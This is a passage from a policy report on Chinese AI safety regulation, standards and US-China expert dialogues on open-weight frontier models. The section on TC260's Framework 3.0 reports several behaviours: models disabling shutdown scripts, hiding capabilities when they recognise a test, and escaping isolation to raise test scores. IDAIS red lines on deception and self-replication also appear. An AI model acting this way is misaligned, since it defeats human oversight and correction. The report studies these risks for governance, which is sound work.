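Requiring safety tests for an export licence would be difficult for practical and political reasons. MOFCOM's expertise is in trade, so it would need a body such as CAICT to run or review the tests, and Chinese testers have published far less on frontier dangers than on content and ordinary faults. The leading companies helped shape the draft and would lobby against a long wait, especially start-ups that depend on a single flagship model. Export law also governs only what leaves the country. If a developer could publish its weights on a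 Chinese website for domestic users, somebody would copy them abroad within hours, so an effective requirement would have to cover domestic publication too.

If MOFCOM refused a licence, foreign governments could not easily tell whether it had found a dangerous capability or wanted to keep a good model for Chinese users. Published criteria and test results would help, but export licensing is usually confidential, and a ministry that also wants to protect China's technological lead has little reason to explain each refusal.

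## Chinese regulation and technical standards

Export licensing governs what leaves China. Domestic rules apply earlier, requiring a company to pass a test before it opens an AI service to the Chinese public. But the test mostly covers political and social content, and a company that only uploads weights doesn't have to take it. The standards committee TC260 describes the dangers of open models more fully in its voluntary guidance.

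### How a company files a service

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file the service with the regulator. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to include general chatbots.

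Filing has four main steps:

1. The company, or a firm it hires, assesses the training data, the model's answers and its refusals.
2. The company sends the assessment to the CAC's office in its province, with its user agreement, its rules for the people who label data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office checks the documents and puts questions to the model.
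4. The central CAC reviews the application. If it approves, it adds the service to a public list and gives it a filing number.

A company that needs to file cannot properly launch until the CAC accepts its application, so filing works much like a licence. An app that only calls a model someone else has filed goes through a lighter registration with the local CAC office. By the CAC's count, companies had filed 302 services by the end of 2024 and registered another 105 apps and features locally. Filings passed 600 in November 2025. These are counts of services, and one developer may have several.

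TC260 set out what to test in a technical document of February 2024, known as TC260-003. Its main pass marks were:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
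| Harmless questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The questions cover 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in specialised services such as medical information. TC260 also told providers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test questions or pass marks for these risks.

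Adding weapons questions to the same test wouldn't be enough, because a service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That failure rate may be tolerable for biased or inaccurate text, but a model that gave real help in one of every ten conversations about making a pathogen would be extremely dangerous.

### What an upload leaves uncovered

A company has to file only if it provides generated content to the public in mainland China. The Measures expressly exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. Uploaded weights generate nothing until somebody runs them, so on an ordinary reading, uploading them does not create a duty to file. Anyone who then runs the model as a public service in China has to file. If a host in Singapore runs it only for foreign customers, neither the host nor the developer has to file.

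DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax all run public services in China, so they deal with the CAC anyway, but this is of limited help with open weights. The regulator examines a service together with its keyword list and outer filters, which the developer does not upload with the weights. The Measures also don't require a company to finish filing its chatbot before it publishes the underlying model. When a provider finds that its service has generated illegal content, it must stop the output, retrain the model and report the matter, which Moonshot can do only for its own chatbot.

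The rules give developers one indirect reason to file. In the 2024 document, TC260 told companies that build a public service on someone else's base model to choose one that its developer has filed. A developer that wants Chinese business customers therefore benefits from filing its model, even if it earns nothing from its own chatbot.

The CAC and its partner agencies issued the Measures, so they could close most of the gap by amending them to also require filing when a developer first publishes a frontier model's weights. Unlike an export licence, the requirement would also cover uploads to Chinese platforms. Writing a test suited to a model without filters would be harder.

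### The TC260 framework from 2024 to 2026

TC260 releases its AI Safety Governance Framework every September, during China's cybersecurity week. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy through TC260 without issuing new binding rules.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was already fairly direct about extreme risks. It warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise needed to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and could automate finding and exploiting software flaws. It treated loss of control as a future possibility, in which AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for power. It was mostly favourable to open source, and came closest to a warning about it in noting that flaws in a base model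 can pass to models built on it.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies two main changes, a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes a move from a static list of risks to governance throughout a system's life. Preventing loss of control became one of the framework's governing principles. TC260 now also explained how the weapons danger might arise: training data contains basic theory about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and a model that can also look up documents might help extremists use it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the drafters also worried about the abuse of open-source models.

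TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, has the clearest official Chinese statement of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 writes that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. In the same paragraph, it criticises closed models because the company alone designs their safeguards, outsiders struggle to audit them and users cannot adjust them. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers similarly argue that open weights let security teams inspect models, modify them and use them for defence. Officials could cite the framework to support a release test for open models, but it gives little support for a general preference for closed ones.

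TC260 now puts cyberattacks in their own category. It is concerned about unskilled attackers who give instructions in ordinary language, and about defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples. It also warns that an agent may decide by itself to attack another system to complete a legitimate task.

TC260's discussion of loss of control has moved from speculation to reported incidents. The framework describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that recognised a test and hid their capabilities, and models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. The last example closely resembles the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. TC260 also warns in the preface that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people may fail to foresee or control the pace and direction.

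The framework grades a system's risk by its capability, where people use it and how widely they use it. As under the Shanghai framework, an open-weight developer can judge only capability before release. A cautious grader would have to assume wide use in the worst plausible setting, which would put almost every frontier open model in a high grade, while a lenient one could consider only the developer's own chatbot and overlook how others might use the weights.

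The drafters want companies to evaluate themselves, third parties to verify the results and regulators to make spot checks, as Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies explained in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards. Neither the CAC's filing procedure nor CAICT's testing programme has met that need so far.

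### From guidance to a binding standard

Framework 3.0 is not legally binding. In Hangzhou Net's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can use to supervise companies. Wen also expects companies that follow it to gain customers' trust. Both are weak incentives for developers to follow the framework, and neither comes with a deadline.

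TC260 turns guidance into standards in stages. In January 2025 it published a list of planned standards for implementing Framework 1.0. For an urgent subject it can first issue a technical document or a practice guide, which takes less time than a national standard. A working group then drafts the national standard, collects comments and submits the text for approval. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CNR that industry bodies can also start the process by bringing users and security companies together to write group standards, which may later lead to industry and national ones.

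China's Standardization Law divides national standards into mandatory standards, marked GB, and recommended standards, marked GB/T. The law requires compliance with mandatory standards, while the state only encourages the use of recommended ones. A recommended standard can still become hard to avoid if a law or regulation cites it, a customer writes it into a contract, or a regulator uses it to judge applications.

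The filing test followed this route. TC260-003 came out in February 2024, and its successor, the recommended national standard GB/T 45654, was published in April 2025 and took effect that November. The standard is voluntary, but a company would be unwise to apply for a filing without meeting it. For labels on AI-generated content, the CAC and TC260 published drafts of a regulation and a mandatory standard in September 2024, and both took effect a year later.

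The recommended route took 14 months from technical document to published standard and 20 months to the effective date. If TC260 had started on a standard for open-weight releases when it published Framework 3.0 and kept the same pace, the standard would come out around November 2027 and take effect around May 2028. Moonshot went from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro in just over three months. A standard that named particular models or benchmarks would probably be out of date by the time it was published, so it would be better to specify how to test and who decides.

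TC260 has at least put suitable people in charge of WG9, the working group on AI safety it set up in March 2026. Zhou Bowen, who leads the group, directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-wrote the framework with yellow and red lines. He is the person best placed to bring such thresholds into national standards, and he already knows them well. According to Concordia AI, the vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a state security evaluation centre. At the first meeting Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks.

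The group's early work is more ordinary. TC260's priorities for 2026 were the grading of AI applications, companies' security maturity, human-like chat services, agents, guardrails, and data protection. Agents and guardrails bear on frontier safety, but the list has no item on testing dangerous capabilities or publishing weights. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the May meeting and discussed 16 proposed national standards.

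Courts may also give standards some force. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that, under a recent opinion from the Supreme People's Court, a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it is at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A published standard would give judges an obvious measure of that care, and a developer that had ignored it would struggle to deny fault.

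### The Cybersecurity Law, the CAC's warnings and the draft AI laws

Lawmakers added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 2026. In it, the state promises to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthen ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* calls the clause mainly a policy signal that creates no new duties for developers and doesn't address the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* also says it contains no detailed obligations, but describes it as a statutory basis for later rules. Both descriptions are fair, because companies cannot breach the clause itself but the CAC could cite it when writing binding rules.

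Official concern about extreme risks grew during 2026. Earlier, CAICT had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, and a government white paper on arms control had discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but not biological weapons or cyberattacks. By 10 September 2026, AI Safety in China had reported that the CAC had flagged both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. The CAC's view carries more weight than CAICT's because the CAC decides which services may launch, but its warnings did not change the filing test.

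AI's hacking ability seems to have done the most to change Chinese policymakers' minds. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* reports that they had focused on immediate problems such as deepfakes and child safety until they saw what the best models could do in cyberattacks. That September, the head of China's spy agency warned that AI could endanger national security, and a small team in California said it had used AI to build a worm that could compromise millions of WeChat accounts.

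A general AI law could turn such concerns into legal duties. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft. Two groups of scholars have written their own drafts. One group, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a dedicated regulator, separate duties for foundation models and licences for high-risk activities. The other, centred on the China University of Political Science and Law, published its draft in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, ETO AGORA's translation of that text, covers the development of AI as well as its provision and use. A law that covers development would apply to open-weight developers even if they offered no service.

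Both groups have generally wanted to protect open source. Their earlier drafts encourage it and would reduce or remove liability for people who release AI freely and meet certain conditions. Reducing liability is sensible for a student's small model, but much riskier for a 2.8-trillion-parameter one unless the conditions include tests for dangerous capabilities. In 2026 both groups gave more attention to extreme risks. The Academy's outline for the next version of its draft calls for developers of foundation models to monitor, assess and prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures, and extends this to agents.

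Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, law scholars at Tongji University, have the most specific proposal on open models. They argue that open models do not urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capability could quickly change this. They say China lacks good ways to assess the models' risks and track their spread. They propose a permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Center that brings together industry, safety experts and regulators. They also sort models into three levels by capability and by how far they can spread, with the highest level for models that would pose a serious threat if used maliciously. The centre would need access to a model before publication to have much effect.

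On 3 November 2026 China's planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and write safety standards for every stage from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that the legislation would also cover data, computing power and algorithms, and that officials gave no timetable. The mention of development is encouraging because the filing regime starts only at deployment, but the announcement does not commit the government to any particular rule on weights.

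### Comparison with Western and international standards

Framework 3.0 and the leading American company frameworks now describe many of the same dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) likewise presents a third version of Google DeepMind's framework that covers a wider set of risks. Framework 3.0 differs more from the American frameworks in what a test result leads to and who decides.

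| | China's filing standard | Framework 3.0 | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Training data and generated content | Risks from false answers to loss of control | Four severe risks |
| How it measures | Sample sizes and pass marks | Grades based on use, capability and scale | Tiers for each risk |
| Who decides | The CAC | Companies, with regulators free to use it as a yardstick | OpenAI |
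| Where it applies | Services for the Chinese public | Any AI system, as guidance | OpenAI's own models |

In China, an authority outside the company can thus stop a launch, but it tests for content. OpenAI tests for severe risks and decides for itself whether to launch. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a US evaluation group, draws mainly on the code of practice for the EU AI Act, so Western companies are also starting to write their frameworks around legal duties.

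China also defines AI safety more broadly. TC260 counts foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. Chinese officials and foreign testers are unlikely to agree on whether a shared definition should include this risk, so the two sides would do better to share individual tests than whole frameworks.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management, describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and review its work. China adopted it as a national standard in 2024, so Chinese and foreign companies can follow the same procedure without a treaty between their governments. But the standard does not set a level of hacking or biological capability at which a developer should keep a model's weights private.

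### Tests and definitions that could be shared

Zhou Bowen proposed at WG9's first meeting that countries explore recognising each other's evaluation results. Open weights make this easier because testers in London and Shanghai can download the same files and confirm that they match, whereas a closed model may change between tests. The testers would still have to agree on how to run the test.

The number of attempts alone can change a result dramatically. Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in one of ten tries. If 10% is its true success rate and the tries are independent, a tester who allows ten tries will see at least one success with probability

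1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Two laboratories could accurately report scores of 10% and 65% for the same model if they tested it under different conditions. A shared protocol would therefore specify the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and whether the testers have removed the model's refusals.

The behaviour TC260 describes in Framework 3.0 would be a good starting point for shared tests. Testers could tell a model to shut down during a task and count how often it interferes with the shutdown script. They could compare its scores when a test is obvious and when it is disguised, or watch whether it tries to leave an isolated environment. None of these tests reveals how to build a weapon, and American and Chinese developers have seen such behaviour in their own models. Cyberattack exercises on artificial networks would also be fairly easy to share.

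Tests for biological weapons are more sensitive because a detailed set of questions and answers could help an attacker. Institutes could agree on the subjects, the skill level of the imagined user and the scoring rules while each keeps its own questions secret.

The two sides could also share incident definitions. In September 2025, TC260 published a practice guide for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, though it doesn't explicitly cover frontier risks. OpenAI's framework also has procedures for critical safety incidents and external reporting. If both sides agreed on what counts as an escape from a test environment, each could at least understand a warning from the other.

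### Strong powers, used mainly for content

Many Chinese experts believe their country is ahead on AI governance. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports their view that China has a fairly comprehensive system across many agencies and industries, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. Some ask why Americans should lead the conversation on safety. They have a point, since the CAC can keep a chatbot off the market and hundreds of services have gone through its procedure. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes binding rules on AI companions, which show that regulators can act on a specific harm without waiting for a general AI law.

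Critics respond that the state uses these powers for other purposes. A column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results with any release over the past year, and argues that Beijing should demand more of its own industry before it tries to set global rules. The filing test supports the critics because it sets pass marks for political content but not for weapons, and companies have responded by focusing on what the regulator measures.

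The critics are right about how the system works today, but it could do what the experts suggest. The CAC already has a pre-launch check, companies that submit to it and a network of provincial offices. It would have to extend the check to the publication of weights and add tests for dangerous capabilities. Officials who can spot a forbidden political answer will not know whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work, so the CAC would need specialists from places like Shanghai AI Laboratory and the national cybersecurity emergency team, both of which already have leading roles in WG9.

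## Unofficial expert dialogues

Many of the specialists that Chinese regulators would need for a stricter release test already meet foreign scientists in unofficial talks. These talks have produced detailed safety proposals, and since April 2026 some have dealt specifically with open weights. Chinese research and testing bodies have adopted some of the proposals' language, but the talks have had little visible effect on the developers. Nobody from DeepSeek or Moonshot signed the best-known joint statements of 2023 to 2025. Two leaders of Z.ai did sign, but the company apparently still had no safety framework two years later.

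### How the talks work

In a Track II dialogue, experts from different countries talk without representing their governments. Track 1.5 talks also include officials, who attend in a private capacity. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) describes a typical example. In August 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's international department and the Asia Society, a US non-profit, brought together about 40 officials, scholars and business figures to discuss relations between the two countries in general.

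*When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of dialogues on AI at think tanks and universities. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 that Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial (Track II) channels between China and the West.

The convener of an unofficial dialogue chooses the subject and invites the participants. They often meet under the Chatham House rule, which lets them use what they hear but not reveal who said it. A Chinese adviser can therefore try out an idea on an American one without either government having proposed it. In July 2025, Concordia AI and its partners, including the Carnegie Endowment and two Tsinghua University centres, held a workshop under the rule in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. After meeting, some groups publish a joint statement, while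 others only brief people at home.

Ideas from the dialogues reach Chinese officials mainly through the participants. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that Chinese academics often advise senior leaders and are a main route for policy ideas. Two regular participants are particularly well placed. Xue Lan of Tsinghua advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Fu Ying, also at Tsinghua, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

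The hosts of these meetings are usually easier to identify than the funders. Singapore's government openly organises its own exchange, but most think tanks and non-profits name their partners and say little about their donors. A suspicious official in either capital has reason to ask who paid, since funders can influence the guest list and the agenda.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

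The best-documented channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which four scientists started in October 2023. They were Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu now at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings with local partners. Silicon UK reported that a non-profit in Berkeley, California, supported the series.

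The participants draft a statement over a day or more and then present it in private. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* records that they met senior Chinese officials and chief executives in Beijing in 2024, and officials and technology executives in Shanghai in 2025. It does not name the executives.

| Meeting | Main proposals | Notable Chinese signatories |
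|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines for AI systems | Zhang Peng (chief executive, Zhipu), Li Hang (head of research, ByteDance), Fu Ying, Xue Lan |
| Venice, September 2024 | Early-warning thresholds, safety cases, research on verification | Tang Jie (chief scientist, Zhipu), Andrew Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan |
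| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety checks by developers, verifiable red lines, systems that are safe by design | Zhu Yibo (co-founder, StepFun), Wei Kai and Hu Naying (CAICT), Fu Ying, Xue Lan |
| London, April 2026 | Testing and delayed release of models with dangerous cyber capabilities, limits on biological misuse | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

At Ditchley Park the scientists mainly agreed that uncontrolled development could pose unacceptable risks to humanity. They were more specific in Beijing five months later. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes these limits:

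- **Replication and improvement:** no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
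- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" on these lines. The signatories also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Under their proposals, countries would admit foreign AI products only from places whose rules met a global standard, and developers would have to show that their systems would not cross any of the lines. They also wanted companies and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

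Several of the lines concern what a system can do, which suits open weights because the developer cannot control how others use them. But the lines are hard to apply without agreed measurements, which the signatories left to later research. For example, Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in the joint UK and US test, so a strict reader could say it crossed the cyberattack line. Moonshot could reply that nobody had shown serious financial losses.

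IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, turns to enforcement and proposes early-warning thresholds at the level of capability where a model may be approaching a red line. Above a threshold, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. Independent experts might have to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. Countries would also agree on incident reporting and contingency plans, and fund research into ways of checking each other's claims.

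Some of this plan, such as continuous monitoring after deployment and automatic checks that could safely shut a model down, works only while the developer still runs the model. Neither the Beijing nor the Venice statement mentions open weights.

The Shanghai meeting dealt with deception. Concordia AI noted that earlier statements had mostly described future risks, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' controls. They asked governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring, and wanted an international body to coordinate standards for red lines that outsiders could verify.

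The London statement is the most useful one for open-weight developers. Its full text appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The participants expected that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level hacking capabilities within a year. They proposed that governments and developers jointly set cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing before deployment and a delayed release. They considered delay especially important for open weights because releasing them is irreversible. During the delay, vetted defenders would get early access so they could fix vulnerabilities. The signatories wanted a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", which goes further than either pledge Chinese companies have signed.

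For biology, they recommended that developers of open models filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. They called this one of the few measures available for open weights, though it would only slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

### Other channels

The Brookings Institution has run a longer dialogue on AI and national security with a Tsinghua centre led by Fu Ying. David Edelman had taken part in a Track II dialogue on the subject for seven years when he and Hass recorded *From Geneva*, a podcast made beside a UN conference on AI and security (Hass and Edelman, 2026). They discussed AI-enabled cyber and biological risks as concerns that the United States and China share. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue brings in people who understand defence and diplomacy, but it is less suited to settling how a company should test a model before uploading it.

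The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in separate talks in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings. The Chinese participants were mostly academics and policy experts, including people from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu reportedly did not attend.

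Singapore's meetings are closer to Track 1.5, because the government organises them and officials contribute. The second took place on 18 and 19 May 2026. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped prepare the resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all in a personal capacity.

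The report estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. It recommends testing the worst case before release by deliberately retraining the model to cause harm. It calls careful filtering of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out" after release. Its other priorities are lasting ways to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, tools for tracing harmful models, and preparing society for misuse that no developer can prevent. The contributors agreed on what to research, which is easier for competing companies than agreeing on when to withhold a model. The report describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document.

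Concordia AI holds forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where foreign scientists and Chinese policy advisers speak in public. The 2024 forum, with Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen, covered safety research, testing, guidance and international cooperation. In 2026 Bengio, Zhou, Xue Lan, Alondra Nelson and Amandeep Singh Gill discussed open weights, self-improving AI and global governance. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, told Sixth Tone that year that discussion in China had turned more towards cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The forums give Chinese developers an easy way to hear foreign concerns but don't require participants to agree to anything.

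### CnAISDA

CnAISDA is the closest thing China has to a permanent office for these contacts. It grew out of China's lack of representation among AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and a year later ten members, including the EU, formed an international network without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that individual Chinese experts joined some of the network's first meetings in San Francisco, and leaves open whether the organisers had excluded China or Beijing had moved too slowly.

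In Singer and colleagues' account, several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference in June 2024 responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute. The following month, the Party leadership set a goal of creating a system for supervising AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete for the role. The result was a coalition, CnAISDA, so the government did not have to choose between them. CnAISDA introduced itself in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris.

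It has eight members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under the industry ministry

None of the five developers is a member of CnAISDA. Tsinghua provides its contact address. At launch its website was only in English, and CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of its English name.

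CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. Some members test models, but the association itself does not, and it cannot give developers orders. In July 2025, at the event where CnAISDA presented the revised company commitments, an official of China's planning agency confirmed that institutions had founded it with government support. That backing makes it a credible partner for a foreign safety institute that wants to compare test methods, but a foreign government that wants Moonshot to delay a release would have to approach a ministry or Moonshot itself.

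Fu Ying, its best-known advocate, also defends open models. In a newspaper article on the launch, she conceded that people may misuse open-source models more easily but argued that openness makes problems easier to find. She was answering Bengio, who has warned about publishing the weights of increasingly powerful models. The two disagree about releasing weights even though they agreed on the dangers and signed the same statement on red lines in Beijing.

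### Which developers took part

The published lists show whether a developer's staff signed a statement or contributed to a report. The table below covers the first four IDAIS statements, the 2026 Singapore Consensus and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report by Zeng, Wang and colleagues for the China-based World Internet Conference. That report lists company staff alongside Chinese and Western academics.

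| Developer | IDAIS statements, 2023 to 2025 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 | World Internet Conference report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Chief executive (Beijing), chief scientist (Venice) | None | None |
| Alibaba | None | One contributor | Two from Alibaba Cloud |
| MiniMax | None | None | Two |
| DeepSeek | None | None | None |
| Moonshot | None | None | None |

DeepSeek and Moonshot are missing from all of them. Their executives may still have attended some of the meetings with the scientists in Beijing and Shanghai, since the executives who took part remain unnamed. Even if they did, outsiders cannot hold a company to what it said in private.

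Western developers were hardly better represented at IDAIS. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, but nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed any of the first four. American companies participated more in Singapore, where Alibaba was the only one of the five Chinese developers listed.

A signature from a company's leader has not guaranteed much about the company's later conduct either. Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines as chief executive of Zhipu in March 2024. Two months later, Zhipu became the only Chinese company among the first signatories of the Seoul Commitments, and Tang Jie signed the Venice statement that September. The dialogues may have encouraged Zhipu's commitment, but a company already interested in safety was also more likely to send its leaders. ByteDance's head of research also signed the Beijing red lines, but the company never joined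 the Seoul Commitments. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, later advertised GLM-5.3's record score at finding software vulnerabilities.

### Evidence of influence

The clearest trace of the dialogues is in CnAISDA's founding text, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in English and Chinese. The Beijing red lines statement had called for governments to have visibility into the most advanced AI and "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version of the founding text calls for the international community to understand the most advanced systems and be able to curb, in literal translation, the distribution and operation of dangerous models. The English version also repeats the Venice proposals for scientific consensus on risks and red lines and for early-warning thresholds.

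This much overlap is unlikely to be chance. Yao, Xue and Fu signed both IDAIS statements, and Yao's institute co-hosted the launch in Paris. The participants evidently brought their wording into a body with state support, but that falls short of persuading a sceptical ministry. The Chinese version also leaves out the thresholds and asks only for warnings about systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.

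The dialogues may also have influenced the Shanghai framework, whose yellow and red lines resemble the Venice thresholds. Two researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory signed in Venice, and the laboratory published the framework ten months later. But Zhou Bowen had already proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024, four months after the Beijing red lines and before the Venice meeting, so the influence may well have been mutual.

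CAICT's record is mixed. Wei Kai directs its AI institute and also chairs a working group of the AIIA, the body behind the Chinese company pledge. Wei and Hu Naying signed the Shanghai statement on deception in July 2025, and CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark seven months later. The dialogue may have influenced that change, but CAICT could equally have drawn on experiments that AI companies had already published. The day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, CAICT presented the revised commitments it was asking companies to sign. These contained no red lines, although people from CAICT had endorsed red lines as experts.

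Xi Jinping's 2026 speech is weaker evidence of the dialogues' influence than it first seems. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a US institute that campaigns on extreme AI risks, quotes Xi's call to keep AI "always under human control". That wording appeared in ethical norms published under China's science ministry in 2021, two years before IDAIS began. The academic Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that wrote them, so an academic carried the idea to officials, but not through these dialogues.

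Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response and WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) both closely follow the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo that month, warned three months later that humans could lose control of AI that directs its own training. Zheng signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. China's leaders may therefore have heard about loss of control from a domestic adviser with no visible link to IDAIS.

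Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's filtering of training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro also resemble the London proposals. But the access limits at OpenAI and Anthropic were a more obvious example for Z.ai to copy, and the London advice on filtering concerned biology, while Moonshot filtered out hacking material. The dialogues may have made these measures more familiar in China, but no public evidence shows that they caused either decision.

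Unofficial talks may also have prepared the November 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue had covered AI and national security for several years by then. Ryan Hass of Brookings and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, published the article *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* seven months before the statement. Such talks could have shown each side that the other would accept the principle.

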